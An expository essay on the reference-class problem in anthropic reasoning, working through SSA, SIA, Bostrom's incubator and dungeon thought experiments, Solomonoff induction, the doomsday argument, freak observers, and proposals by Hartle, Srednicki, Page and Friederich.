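# Reference classes in anthropic reasoning: which observers a self-locating model should count

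## Observers, reference classes and programs that predict

Anthropic reasoning is the part of probability theory and philosophy that deals with evidence about oneself, namely that one exists and is a particular person at a particular place and time. Cosmologists need it to work out what a theory of a very large universe predicts for observers like themselves. Philosophers know it best from the doomsday argument, in which a person infers from their early place in human history that it will probably be short. In most versions of anthropic reasoning, the reasoner treats itself as a random member of some set of observers, called its reference class, and the conclusion can depend on which set it picks.

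Computer science has a different tradition of thinking about belief, in which a hypothesis is a program and shorter programs get higher probabilities. A program that predicts someone's observations must specify where in the world those observations come from, so the question of the observer's position also arises here, in another form.

### A known world and an unknown position

A passenger on a night train wakes in the dark. She knows that the train leaves at ten, crosses the border at midnight and arrives at six, and that it is running on time. She could therefore say where the train is at any given minute of the night, but she cannot say whether she has crossed the border, because she does not know what time it is.

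More facts about the train will not help the passenger, because she already knows how this world goes and lacks only her own position in it. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own position self-locating, and they represent them with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked position that stands for the reasoner, like a street map with a "you are here" dot. The passenger has one possible world left but many centred worlds, such as one with the dot at ten past eleven and another with the dot at a quarter to four. A glance at her watch would change only where she places herself in that world, whereas news of a delay would change which worlds she considers possible.

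Since her question is "when am I?", we can divide her into observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of an observer, here a minute each. Suppose that she often wakes on such trips and forgets it afterwards, and that she knows from a sleep tracker that she is awake for ten minutes in all before midnight and ninety after it. She can start by weighting all 480 minutes of the journey equally, which gives a probability of 360/480, or 3/4, that she is past the border. Conditioning on being awake then raises this to 90/100. Or she can start with only the waking minutes and get 90/100 directly. When only one world is possible, the choice of starting set doesn't affect the answer, provided the set includes every moment that fits her evidence. The choice starts to matter when several worlds are possible and they hold different numbers of observers.

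The equal weights are themselves a contested assumption. Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, describes a widely held view on which ordinary belief concerns only "objective" propositions, whose truth does not vary with one's location in a world. Schwarz adds that writers who do admit self-locating information tend to treat it as a special case with special rules. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that any such rule is rationally compelling for credences (degrees of belief) that are purely, and not just superficially, self-locating. Adlam argues that, from a practical point of view, those credences encode the reasoner's goals. Adlam's objection to principles of pure reason draws on Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. One can defend 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending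 on how the chord is drawn. Someone must therefore specify the cases before they can be weighted equally. Choosing a reference class looks like a choice of that kind, and if Adlam is right, there may be no correct class to discover.

### Treating yourself as a random sample

Most people who work on these problems adopt some rule. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is at the centre of the debate. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers who actually exist in your reference class. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). A blog post, *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), describes an SSA reasoner as starting from an ordinary prior about what the world is like that leaves her out, and then updating on finding herself in this body and at this position, as though a lottery over the relevant observers had put her there.

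Bostrom begins his case for SSA, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, with a dungeon of one hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners all know this, but none can see the outside of his own cell. Most people say that a prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, which is what SSA recommends.

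One argument for 90% is that if everyone bets on blue, ninety prisoners win, whereas only about fifty would win by flipping coins. Bostrom admits that this is incomplete. A rule with a separate instruction for each named prisoner ("Harry Smith, bet on red; Geraldine Truman, bet on blue") could make all hundred of them win, but they have no information that would let them pick the right rule. Prisoners could also be certain that their cell is the majority colour. They would win just as many bets, but they would stake any sum at any odds, and those in red cells could never learn the truth by Bayesian updating, since a probability of zero stays at zero.

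A better argument looks at the prisoners' bets together. Suppose each prisoner will buy or sell, at price *p*, a ticket that pays 1 if his cell is blue. The group values its 100 tickets at 100*p*, and the tickets pay out exactly 90. An outsider can therefore make a sure profit by selling every prisoner a ticket if *p* is above 0.9, or by buying one from each if *p* is below 0.9, so only a price of 0.9 protects the group. The argument doesn't require that anyone assigned the prisoners to their cells at random. They may have been there since birth, as long as they know nothing that connects their history with the colour.

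The sample can also include people from different centuries. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand receive one many centuries later. If you have an emerald and do not know the date, the sensible bet is the later century, because if everyone with an emerald bets that way, five thousand people win and three lose.

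In Leslie's next variation, a plan calls for rearing two batches of humans, three of one sex and five thousand of the other, and you know that you are one of them and that you are female. Leslie thinks you should be almost certain that the large batch was the female one. Under SSA, you get that result only if the reference class includes the men. With everybody in the class, your chance of being female is 5000/5003 if the large batch is female and 3/5003 if it is male, so your sex is strong evidence. With only women in the class, your chance of being female is 1 either way, so you learn nothing. If Leslie's verdict is right, a reference class can include people who differ from you in a way you have always known about.

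### When the number of observers is in doubt

Every hypothesis so far put the same number of observers in the world, but in Bostrom's next case the number depends on a coin toss. A machine, the incubator, tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it makes one room with a black-bearded man in it. On tails it makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. (Bostrom's version swaps heads and tails.) The rooms are dark, everyone knows the set-up, and you are in one of the rooms. What is your credence in heads while it is dark, and what is it after the lights come on and you see that your beard is black?

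Bostrom shows that if your credence in heads is 1/2 before the lights come on, it must change when you see a black beard, even though the coin is fair and nothing you have seen seems to be about the coin. Before the lights come on, you know that a white beard would rule out heads. If one of two possible discoveries would lower your credence in heads, the other must raise it, or your credences are inconsistent. Under SSA, you were equally likely to be either man on tails, so your overall chance of a white beard was 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and your chance of a black one was 3/4. Heads guarantees a black beard, so your credence in heads after seeing one is (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

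That answer depends on giving heads a probability of 1/2 in the dark, which changes under a second well-known principle, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SIA, you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Tails makes two observers and heads makes one, so in the dark you should give heads only 1/3. Seeing the black beard then raises that to 1/2. Bostrom rejects SIA as implausible, although he grants that its ability to counter the doomsday argument counts in its favor.

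For any number of possible worlds, SSA comes to one formula. Write *w* for a world and *E* for everything you know about yourself:

$$P(w \mid E) \;\propto\; P(w) \times \frac{\text{class members in } w \text{ with evidence } E}{\text{all class members in } w}$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is calculated for every world and then divided by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The numerator is the same for any reference class that includes everyone who shares your evidence, so the choice between such classes affects only the denominator.

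### The man and the chimpanzee

In a variant of this case, a chimpanzee replaces the white-bearded man in the second room. If the coin lands heads, there is one room with a black-bearded man. If it lands tails, there is also a second room with a chimpanzee. You are the man, and you know this whether the lights are on or off. What should your credence in heads be?

Suppose first that chimpanzees do not belong to your reference class. The coin is fair, so P(heads) = P(tails) = 1/2 to begin with. On heads the class has one member, the man, and the chance that a random member is the man is 1. On tails the class again has one member, because the chimpanzee does not count, and the chance is again 1. By Bayes' theorem,

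$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{man}) = \frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times 1} = \frac12.$$

Suppose instead that chimpanzees do belong to it. The prior is the same and so is the heads case. On tails, however, the class now has two members, and the chance that a random member is the man is 1/2. So

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{man}) = \frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac{1/2}{3/4} = \frac23.$$

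The second calculation divides the weight of each outcome equally among its observers. Heads has weight 1/2, and the man gets all of it. Tails also has weight 1/2, but the man gets 1/4 and the chimpanzee gets 1/4. You are not the chimpanzee, so its 1/4 doesn't count. That leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, or odds of two to one for heads.

The man sees exactly the same things in both calculations, and the coin and the machine are the same. All that has changed is his opinion on whether a chimpanzee is the sort of thing he might have been, and that opinion moves his estimate of how a coin fell. It can move it a long way. If tails produced ninety-nine chimpanzees next to the one man, leaving them out would still give 1/2, while letting them in would give 100/101, or about 99%. (Adding SIA restores 1/2 for either class, since it multiplies the weight of tails by the very number that SSA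 divides by.)

I doubt that anyone should rely on the mirror argument to support 2/3 here. With two men in the dark, there is a real stage at which you do not know which of them you are, and your credences at that stage constrain what you may believe afterwards. The man in the new version never wonders whether he is a chimpanzee, so he has to imagine such a stage. Leslie's story of the two batches suggests that this is sometimes legitimate, because the woman in it never wondered about her sex either. But men and apes differ far more than men and women do, and the thought experiments alone do not show how different observers can be before imagining such a stage is no longer legitimate.

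### Programs as hypotheses

SSA needs a prior over worlds. The fair coin supplied one, but questions about the real universe don't come with a prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, that includes its own prior.

Think of everything a reasoner has observed as one string of 0s and 1s. The task is to predict the next bit. A hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string, and it starts with a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. Whenever a new observation comes in, the reasoner throws out every program whose output contradicts it. To predict, she adds up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, does the same for 1, and compares the two sums. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on the method, uses the string 0101 as its illustration. With three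 programs, whose lengths are invented for the purpose, the calculation goes like this:

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 000000… |
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 010101… |
| Print 0101, then 1 for ever | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 010111… |

The shortest program has the most weight at the start but is eliminated at the second bit. After 0101, two programs remain, with weights in the ratio of eight to one. The heavier one prints 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9. If the next bit is 0, the lighter program is eliminated too. The real method does the same with every program. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the man and the chimpanzee, where we assign weights, eliminate what does not fit, and rescale the rest.

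Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a more general version, in which hypotheses may give probabilities instead of flat predictions. If hypothesis *i* has weight *w*(*i*) and gives the string *x* the probability μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), the mixture of all hypotheses gives *x* the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* with a 1 added at the end. Each new bit multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the bit, after which one rescales. A program that makes flat predictions gives each bit a probability of 1 or 0, so throwing programs out is a special case of this.

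A predictor can be scored by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came, summed over the whole run. One term of the mixture ξ(*x*) is *w*(*i*)μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), so ξ(*x*) is never smaller than that term. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log *w*(*i*), which is *L* when the weight is 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. If a 500-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss is at most 500 bits greater than that program's, however long the run.

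### Why a program has to mark its own end

The weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to at most 1, and they do not if every string of bits counts as a program. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of length *n*, so if each had weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

The remedy is to use only self-delimiting programs, whose end the machine can detect from their bits alone. This is equivalent to requiring that no program be the beginning of another. A set of strings with that property is called a prefix code. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

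The sum can never exceed 1 because it adds up the chances of mutually exclusive events. If coin tosses determine the machine's input, the chance that the input begins with a particular program of length *L* is 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. No input can begin with two different programs, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* bases the whole theory on this picture and defines the prior probability of a hypothesis as the chance that random code produces it. More common presentations use the description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a thing, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

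Plain binary numerals are not self-delimiting, because one numeral can be the beginning of another, as 10 (two) is of 101 (five). A self-delimiting program that contains a number, such as an item's position in a list, must therefore use extra bits to show where the number ends, unless another part of the program already fixes how many digits to read.

### Two limits of the method

No computer, however powerful, can run Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance (the halting problem). So we can never know for certain that we have found every program that fits the data.

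An argument that Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no cleverer algorithm can get around this. For any computable predictor, we can build a string by computing its probabilities for the next bit at each step and then writing down a bit to which it gave no more than 1/2. Because the predictor is computable, so is the string. The predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step, on a string that a simple program could have predicted perfectly. So no computable method can eventually master every computable pattern. Solomonoff already saw that his mixture was not computable, and Leonid Levin later made the theory rigorous by admitting hypotheses that can only be approximated step by step.

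A commenter on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) suggests a cut-down version of Solomonoff induction that, at stage *N*, runs every program of up to *N* bits for *N* steps. This takes an absurd but finite amount of computation. The commenter admits that it gives no bound on the distance from the true answer, since a short program that has printed nothing so far may still turn out to fit the data.

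The other limit is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine, a machine that can run any program. Defenders of the method have a good reply up to a point. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, changing machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most *c* bits, and with enough data the predictions of the two machines converge.

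An interpreter of a thousand bits can shift a weight by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>, and the data may take a long time to correct this. People can only use computable approximations to the method, and these do not always converge on one another. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue gives an extreme case, a machine on which every string of bits is a program and no two programs have the same output. On such a machine "the shortest program for *x*" is only a relabelling of *x*, so the choice of labels determines the prior.

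Convergence also applies only to predictions. Two programs that print the same bits forever keep their initial ratio of weights whatever the data, and that ratio depends on the machine. Rival accounts of where a reasoner is in the world can easily predict the same bits, for instance when two identical copies of her always see the same things.

### A common procedure or a bare index

A Solomonoff inductor, the idealised reasoner who follows this method, predicts only her own stream of observations. So a program that simulates every atom in a universe must also pick out the bits that she sees. It might list everything in the simulation that fits a certain description and take, say, the seventh item, or it might read off what is at certain coordinates.

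The difference between the two came up in the comments on a post on LessWrong, an online forum. In the post, physicists have two equally good theories left, and a philosopher who relies on SIA tells them that they need not do the experiment because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. The commenters discussed whether a Solomonoff inductor would agree. One argued that a theory with *n* people in it needs bits to specify *n*. The reply was that a program need only set up a universe in which *n* people exist, and that it could point directly at the inductor's input without recognising any agents. The exchange also raised a doubt about whether the number of agents in a world is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always work it out.

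To get round this, a commenter proposed limiting the reference class to agents that can be "found using the same procedure as yourself". A program that predicts your observations must have found you, so its procedure works in your case, and the commenter inferred that the other members of the class would be decidable too. In the coin example, a search for bearded men would exclude the chimpanzee, while a search for primates would include it.

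The answer was that there may be no separate procedure of this kind. What identifies you inside the program could be "some sort of hard-coded index". The inductor does consider all possible indices, since she considers all programs and discards the ones that contradict the data. But she is not one of the programs, so her sifting does not give any single program a list of candidates to serve as a reference class. The next reply was that this is right, and that a reference class is "a property of some models, not all models".

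## Rules proposed for fixing the class

SSA does not specify a reference class, so the commenters who wanted to count only the agents that one procedure finds were proposing a rule for choosing one. Philosophers and cosmologists had already proposed several other rules, which do not mention programs and differ mainly in how wide they make the class. A person using the widest class can infer from her birth rank that humanity will probably end soon, while the narrowest class prevents astronomers in a large enough universe from learning the temperature of the sky.

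### Every observer

The universal class contains every observer who ever exists. Researchers who use it don't have to decide which differences between observers matter, but they still have to decide what counts as an observer.

Its best-known product is the doomsday argument. Suppose that you are the 100 billionth human in order of birth, and compare two futures. In one, humanity dies out after 200 billion people have lived. In the other, it lasts until 200 trillion have. To keep the sums simple, assume that there are no observers except humans. A random member of a class of *N* humans has a chance of 1/*N* of holding any particular rank, so

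$$\frac{P(\text{your rank} \mid 200\text{ billion})}{P(\text{your rank} \mid 200\text{ trillion})} = \frac{1/(2\times10^{11})}{1/(2\times10^{14})} = 1000.$$

If you thought the two futures equally likely beforehand, you should now give the shorter one a probability of 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. If you started at only 1%, your odds of 1 to 99 become 1000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

This is not a general preference for small populations, as Bostrom points out in *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Someone who has no idea of her birth rank learns nothing from SSA about how long humanity will last. The shift comes from discovering that you are early, because a 100 billionth human exists in both futures but makes up a much smaller share of the long one. (SIA cancels the shift, since it favours the long future by the same factor of 1000.)

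If the class includes only people who consider the doomsday argument, the result depends on how many people ever do so in each future. Suppose a million people have done so up to now, including you. If one in a thousand of all future people does, the class ends up with about 101 million members in the short future and 200 billion in the long one, and the ratio rises to about 2000 to 1. If everyone loses interest within a century, the class may end up with the same ten million members in both futures. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and your rank is no evidence about extinction. With this class, the argument supports the conclusion that few people will ever consider it, and people could lose interest in it without humanity dying out.

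Leslie, one of the argument's main defenders, accepts this freedom. He holds that you may draw the class more or less as you like, provided your question is about the future of the beings in it. The class would include humans' much-altered descendants if you want to know what lies ahead for humans and those descendants together, but not if you care only about people like those alive today. Bostrom calls this proposal unworkable.

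Leslie's rule gives conflicting answers when both classes bear on one question. Suppose that 200 billion ordinary humans will live in any case, and you want to know whether 200 trillion enhanced descendants will follow them. If the class includes only ordinary humans, your chance of having your rank is 1 in 200 billion whether or not the descendants follow, so a starting credence of 1/2 that they will stays at 1/2. If the class also includes the descendants, that credence drops to about 1/1000. Leslie permits either class, but nobody can sensibly hold both credences in the same event.

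Bostrom's worry about the universal class comes from several stories about Adam and Eve. If they conceive a child, billions of people will descend from them, and if they don't, nobody else will ever live. If the class includes everyone, being one of the first two people out of billions would be extremely unlikely, so they can be almost certain that Eve will not conceive, whatever they know about biology. Leslie accepts such results. Bostrom treats them as a reason against making the universal class compulsory, though not a conclusive one.

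### Only your exact counterparts

The minimal class contains only the observer-moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from yours. Two observer-moments are indistinguishable if neither can tell which of the two it is. This is true of two brains in exactly the same state, but not of a moment with a pain in the toe and a moment with a pain in the finger. The definition is precise, and it blocks the doomsday argument. You know your birth rank, so everyone in your minimal class has the same belief about theirs, and you are certain to find yourself with that belief whether humanity ends soon or lasts a long time.

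Cosmology raises the problem of freak observers, which form by chance. Black holes emit radiation at random, and there is a minute chance that the radiation will include a human brain in any given state. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) argues that in a sufficiently large universe there is therefore an observer for every possible experience, including that of reading an instrument that does not exist.

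The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, has a temperature of about 2.7 K. Suppose we are comparing the theory that this is its true temperature with a theory that the true temperature is 3.1 K. In a large enough universe, somebody observes 2.7 K under both theories, so the fact that somebody observes it supports neither. Requiring the observation to be genuine doesn't help, because a random fluctuation can also produce a working instrument and a patch of space at an unusual temperature. Bostrom instead uses the stronger evidence that *we* observe 2.7 K, and uses SSA to give that evidence a probability.

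Whether this works depends on the reference class. Suppose that under T1 a million observers measure 2.7 K and one measures 3.1 K, that under T2 one measures 2.7 K and a million measure 3.1 K, and that you measure 2.7 K. Suppose also that all those who measure 2.7 K are alike in every other respect.

| Reference class | Chance of 2.7 K under T1 | Chance of 2.7 K under T2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
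| Everyone who measures | 1,000,000/1,000,001 | 1/1,000,001 | a million to one |
| Only those indistinguishable from you | 1,000,000/1,000,000 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | one to one |

With the minimal class, the measurement provides no evidence. Bostrom proves this in general, and the SSA formula shows why. Everyone in the minimal class shares your evidence, so the fraction in the formula is 1 in every world that contains any members of the class. An observation can therefore only rule out worlds in which nobody makes it.

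Bostrom adds an example that doesn't need a vast universe. Three men are in separate rooms. Under one theory two of them have black beards and one has a white beard, and under the other one has a black beard and two have white ones. Each man knows the colour of his own beard, and yours is black. The minimal class leaves the theories at 1/2 each, whereas a class of all three men gives 2/3 to the theory with two black beards. Bostrom thinks 2/3 is clearly right, but he argues for it by analogy with the cosmological case, and the example is less convincing on its own. As with the man and the chimpanzee, you never wondered which of them you were, so 1/2 is not obviously a mistake. It is much harder to accept the minimal class's result in the cosmological case, which is that radio telescope observations give us no evidence about the sky.

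The minimal class does better with measurements that nobody has made yet. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, argue that the ideal class for predicting an experiment is the set of all observers with exactly your information. When these observers carry out the experiment, they get different results, and the probability of a result is the fraction of them who get it. An astronomer who has not yet made the measurement can therefore derive one prediction from T1 and another from T2. To explain a value that we have already measured, Garriga and Vilenkin ignore our knowledge of it and use a broader class, whose members share all our other information.

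### Copies, tapes and functions

Even the minimal class may be hard to limit. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, start with a computer that faithfully simulates your brain. They assume the simulation has your thoughts and so belongs in your class. On that assumption, if someone makes a hundred such simulations of your brain while you sleep, you should wake up thinking the odds are a hundred to one that you are a simulation.

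They then add a second computer, which copies each state of the first into its own memory without calculating anything. The copier's states do not cause one another, which seems a reason to exclude it from the class. But suppose that after copying each state it also calculates that state, and stores a result that is already there. This redundant step can hardly turn a non-observer into an observer. If the copier does belong in the class, it should not matter whether it gets its data from a cable or a magnetic tape, or whether its memory works if nothing ever reads it. In that case, perhaps the tape alone belongs in the class.

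A compressed tape should count as much as an ordinary one. Since a fixed function produces each brain state from the one before, a tape could hold only the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a decoder could compute the brain states from them. The argument then extends easily to the function itself, which may exist as a mathematical object without any tape or computer.

Schneider and Olum find no clear criterion for where to stop. Compression looks like the weakest step, because a suitable decoder can turn any data into any other data, and it is odd to credit the tape with thoughts that are almost entirely in the decoder. But anyone who stops at compression has to explain why an uncompressed tape is different.

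Counting all identical copies as a single observer does not help. Schneider and Olum imagine ten groups of a hundred simulations, each group backing a different horse in a ten-horse race. The members of a group are identical until the race is over, when the program makes a different tiny change to each of the hundred winners, too small for them to notice. Under this rule there are now 100 winners and only 9 losers, because each losing group still counts as one observer. Everyone's confidence in having won should jump from 1/10 to 100/109, perhaps before anyone has announced the result.

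Every wider class contains the minimal one, so these puzzles affect all the rules and give no reason to prefer a wide class to a narrow one.

### Classes that differ from moment to moment

Bostrom looks for something between the extremes by moving from observers to observer-moments. Under his Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. The passenger on the night train reasoned this way when she gave equal weight to each of her waking minutes. The length of a moment doesn't matter, as long as all moments are equally long.

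His Observation Equation turns this into a general rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{m \in M_e \cap M_h} P(w_m)/n_m}{\displaystyle\sum_{m \in M_e} P(w_m)/n_m}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *e* is your evidence and *m* is a possible observer-moment. *M<sub>e</sub>* is the set of possible moments that have your evidence, and *M<sub>h</sub>* is the set of possible moments for which *h* is true, so the upper sum runs over moments that fit both. *w<sub>m</sub>* is the world that *m* belongs to, *P*(*w<sub>m</sub>*) is that world's prior probability, and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of moments in that world that belong to the reference class of *m*. Each term is therefore one moment's equal share of its world's prior. The lower sum adds the same kind of term for every moment with your evidence, whether or not *h* is true, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

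This is the SSA formula with moments in place of observers, except that different moments may have different reference classes. Bostrom lets the classes differ in the incubator case, where heads produces a black-bearded man, and tails produces a black-bearded man and a white-bearded one. In this version, each man spends an hour in the dark and an hour in the light. Each hour counts as one moment, so there are two moments on heads and four on tails.

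A man in the light sees that his beard is black. If all moments are in one class, the heads term is 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 and the tails term is 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8, so he gives heads a probability of 2/3. If there are instead three classes: moments in the dark, moments of knowing that one's beard is black, and moments of knowing that it is white, then he is alone in his class whether the coin lands heads or tails. Both terms are then 1/2, so he gives heads a probability of 1/2. In the dark, the answer is also 1/2.

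Bostrom had argued that a man who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 in the dark must move to 2/3 when he sees that his beard is black. He now thinks this argument overlooked that the man in the light has also lost the knowledge that "this moment is in the dark", and that "this moment" now refers to a different moment. The man therefore need not adopt the credence he would get by conditioning his earlier beliefs on his beard colour. Bostrom claims only that separate reference classes for the dark and light moments are permissible, which is enough to make the doomsday argument inconclusive.

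The permission can cost the man money. In the dark, his credence in heads given a black beard is 2/3, so he would pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads if his beard is black and refunds his money if it is white. If the lights come on and his beard is black, he values the ticket at 50 cents and will sell it back for 51. He then loses 15 cents whether the coin landed heads or tails. Bostrom can answer that the prices belong to two observer-moments with different information, but both observer-moments belong to the man who loses the money.

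Solving the freak-observer problem requires a reference class wider than the minimal one, and rejecting the verdict on Adam and Eve requires one narrower than the universal class. Bostrom suspects that the choice between these limits will always be partly subjective. He compares it to choosing a prior, where many philosophers already accept that reasonable people may start from different probabilities.

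He does consider a test that might narrow the choice. One would adopt whichever way of reasoning is correct for the largest expected fraction of the moments that use it. But calculating that fraction requires credences, which depend on the rule one has already adopted. The test might at most eliminate rules that do badly by their own standards.

Some conclusions depend less than others on the subjective part. The next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, shows that a class only slightly wider than the minimal one can deal with freak observers. Suppose the class includes people who differ from you only in which of ten values, from 2.66 to 2.75 K, they read. Under T1, nearly all of them read 2.70 K. Under T2, they are all deluded, and since delusions favour no particular value, only about one in ten reads 2.70 K. A reading of 2.70 K therefore favours T1 by ten to one. The ratio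 grows if the class also lets other details vary, because deluded observers differ in those at random too. Bostrom proposes that an application is more rigorous the fewer requirements it places on the class. By that standard, the inference to 2.7 K is good science, while the doomsday argument needs a rather special class that one may well reject.

### Humans and Jovians

Some physicists doubt that we should treat ourselves as random members of any class. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) compare a theory on which many intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere with a theory on which none do. If you are a random intelligent being in the solar system, your chance of being human is *H*/(*H* + *J*), where *H* is the number of humans and *J* the number of Jovians. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) adds figures to the case. If the priors are equal and over 99% of intelligent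 beings are Jovians under the first theory, this reasoning gives less than a 1% chance that Jovians exist, before anyone has looked for them.

Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. The factor *H*/(*H* + *J*) would be correct if someone had picked a being at random and told us the result, but nobody did. If noticing that one is human were a random draw, Hartle and Srednicki would have to square the factor because they are both human, and that is plainly wrong. They would instead ask how probable each theory makes the data we have, which is the known number of humans, and would sum over every possible number of Jovians because we have not counted the Jovians. They also point out that we are not typical of some classes, such as compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kg.

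The lack of a random draw cannot settle the matter by itself, because the betting argument for 90% in Bostrom's dungeon does not depend on one. The method that Hartle and Srednicki recommend also shares the main defect of the minimal class. They accept that our data cannot distinguish two theories if both make it certain that those data occur at least once somewhere, as T1 and T2 do in a vast universe.

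In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) objects to using the probability that somebody somewhere sees the data as a theory's likelihood. He requires that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible sets of data add up to 1. In a very large universe, the probability that somebody sees a cosmic background temperature of 2.7 K is nearly 1, and so is the probability that somebody sees 3.1 K, so these two alone add up to nearly 2. The theory therefore needs a way to divide the probability among the observations, and a reference class is one way to do it.

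Hartle and Srednicki also claim that no data support our typicality in any class of observers. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies that you can gather such data in a few minutes by comparing your characteristics with those of the world's population. This comparison can show that you are a fairly typical human, but not that humans are typical of intelligent beings. The paper relies on a thought experiment for that broader claim.

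### Testing the class like a theory

Srednicki and Hartle (2009) later treated typicality as an assumption to test. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, they consider a universe with many copies of our data and call a probability distribution over which copy we are a xerographic distribution, or ξ. A uniform ξ over some class means that we are typical of that class. They argue that observation never tests a theory *T* alone in such a universe, and that scientists should assign priors to pairs (*T*, ξ) and update them by Bayes' theorem.

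In their example, a universe goes through many cycles, each either red or blue all over, and observers can arise in any cycle. Say that all 100 cycles are red under one theory and only 10 are under the other, and that observers almost certainly exist in at least one red cycle under both. You see red. The probabilities of this are:

| Theory | Typical of all observers | Typical of those who see red |
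|---|---|---|
| All cycles red | 1 | 1 |
| 10 of 100 cycles red | 1/10 | 1 |

Seeing red favours the all-red theory by ten to one if the reference class is wide, but favours neither theory if the class is narrow. Under the 10-red theory, seeing red also favours the narrow class over the wide one by ten to one, a result Srednicki and Hartle describe as trivial.

The proposal has a serious weakness, because judging classes by fit favors a class that makes evidence useless. A class that contains only people with your data always fits that data perfectly. If the four pairs start with equal priors, the all-red theory ends at 2/3.1, or 65%, instead of the 91% it gets from the wide class alone. Even if only one cycle in a billion were red under the rival theory, the all-red theory could not get above 2/3, because the rival theory paired with the narrow class would still fit the data perfectly.

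Srednicki and Hartle also want a theory, paired with a probability distribution ξ over the observers who share our data, to predict new data. They apply this to Boltzmann brains, freak observers that arise from thermal or vacuum fluctuations. In a universe that lasts forever, infinitely many arise, and some share all our data. Such a brain will almost certainly see disorder next. If ξ makes us equally likely to be any observer who shares our data, we can make no firm predictions, whereas a ξ that favours those near the Big Bang gives the usual predictions. Srednicki and Hartle accept that we do not know that we are not Boltzmann brains, but they argue that assuming we are not makes science possible, and that successful predictions then support the assumption.

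Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, denies that one can test a xerographic distribution. Exactly one hypothesis about a coin's bias is true, because the coin has an actual bias, but the only xerographic distribution that is true in that sense is the trivial one that gives probability 1 to the observer you actually are.

Friederich illustrates the point with a prisoner in Bostrom's dungeon who learns that her cell is blue. If she treats the uniform distribution over all hundred prisoners as a hypothesis, the discovery doesn't rule it out, since it gave blue a probability of 9/10. But it also gives a probability of 1/10 to her being in a red cell, which she now knows is false. Friederich would have her update the distribution itself, so that she assigns a probability of 1/90 to being each prisoner in a blue cell and 0 to being any of the others.

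The dungeon example is not decisive, because Srednicki and Hartle could say that ξ records what the prisoner should have expected before she found out, just as we can still hold that a coin is fair after seeing how it landed. The objection that there is no true ξ is harder to answer, because no run of observations could reveal which beings you might have been in the way that repeated tosses show how a coin behaves.

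### Everyone you could be

Friederich's rule builds on Garriga and Vilenkin's proposal to count only observers with identical information, which he finds too narrow. The prisoners in the dungeon have different memories, yet each can reasonably assign a probability of 1/100 to being in any given cell, because nothing in his memories indicates which cell is his. Friederich's background information constraint therefore includes exactly those observers who you could be, given your background information.

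The rule excludes Jovians from the reference class because our background information includes that we are human and live on Earth. None of us could therefore be a Jovian, so our being human is not evidence about Jupiter.

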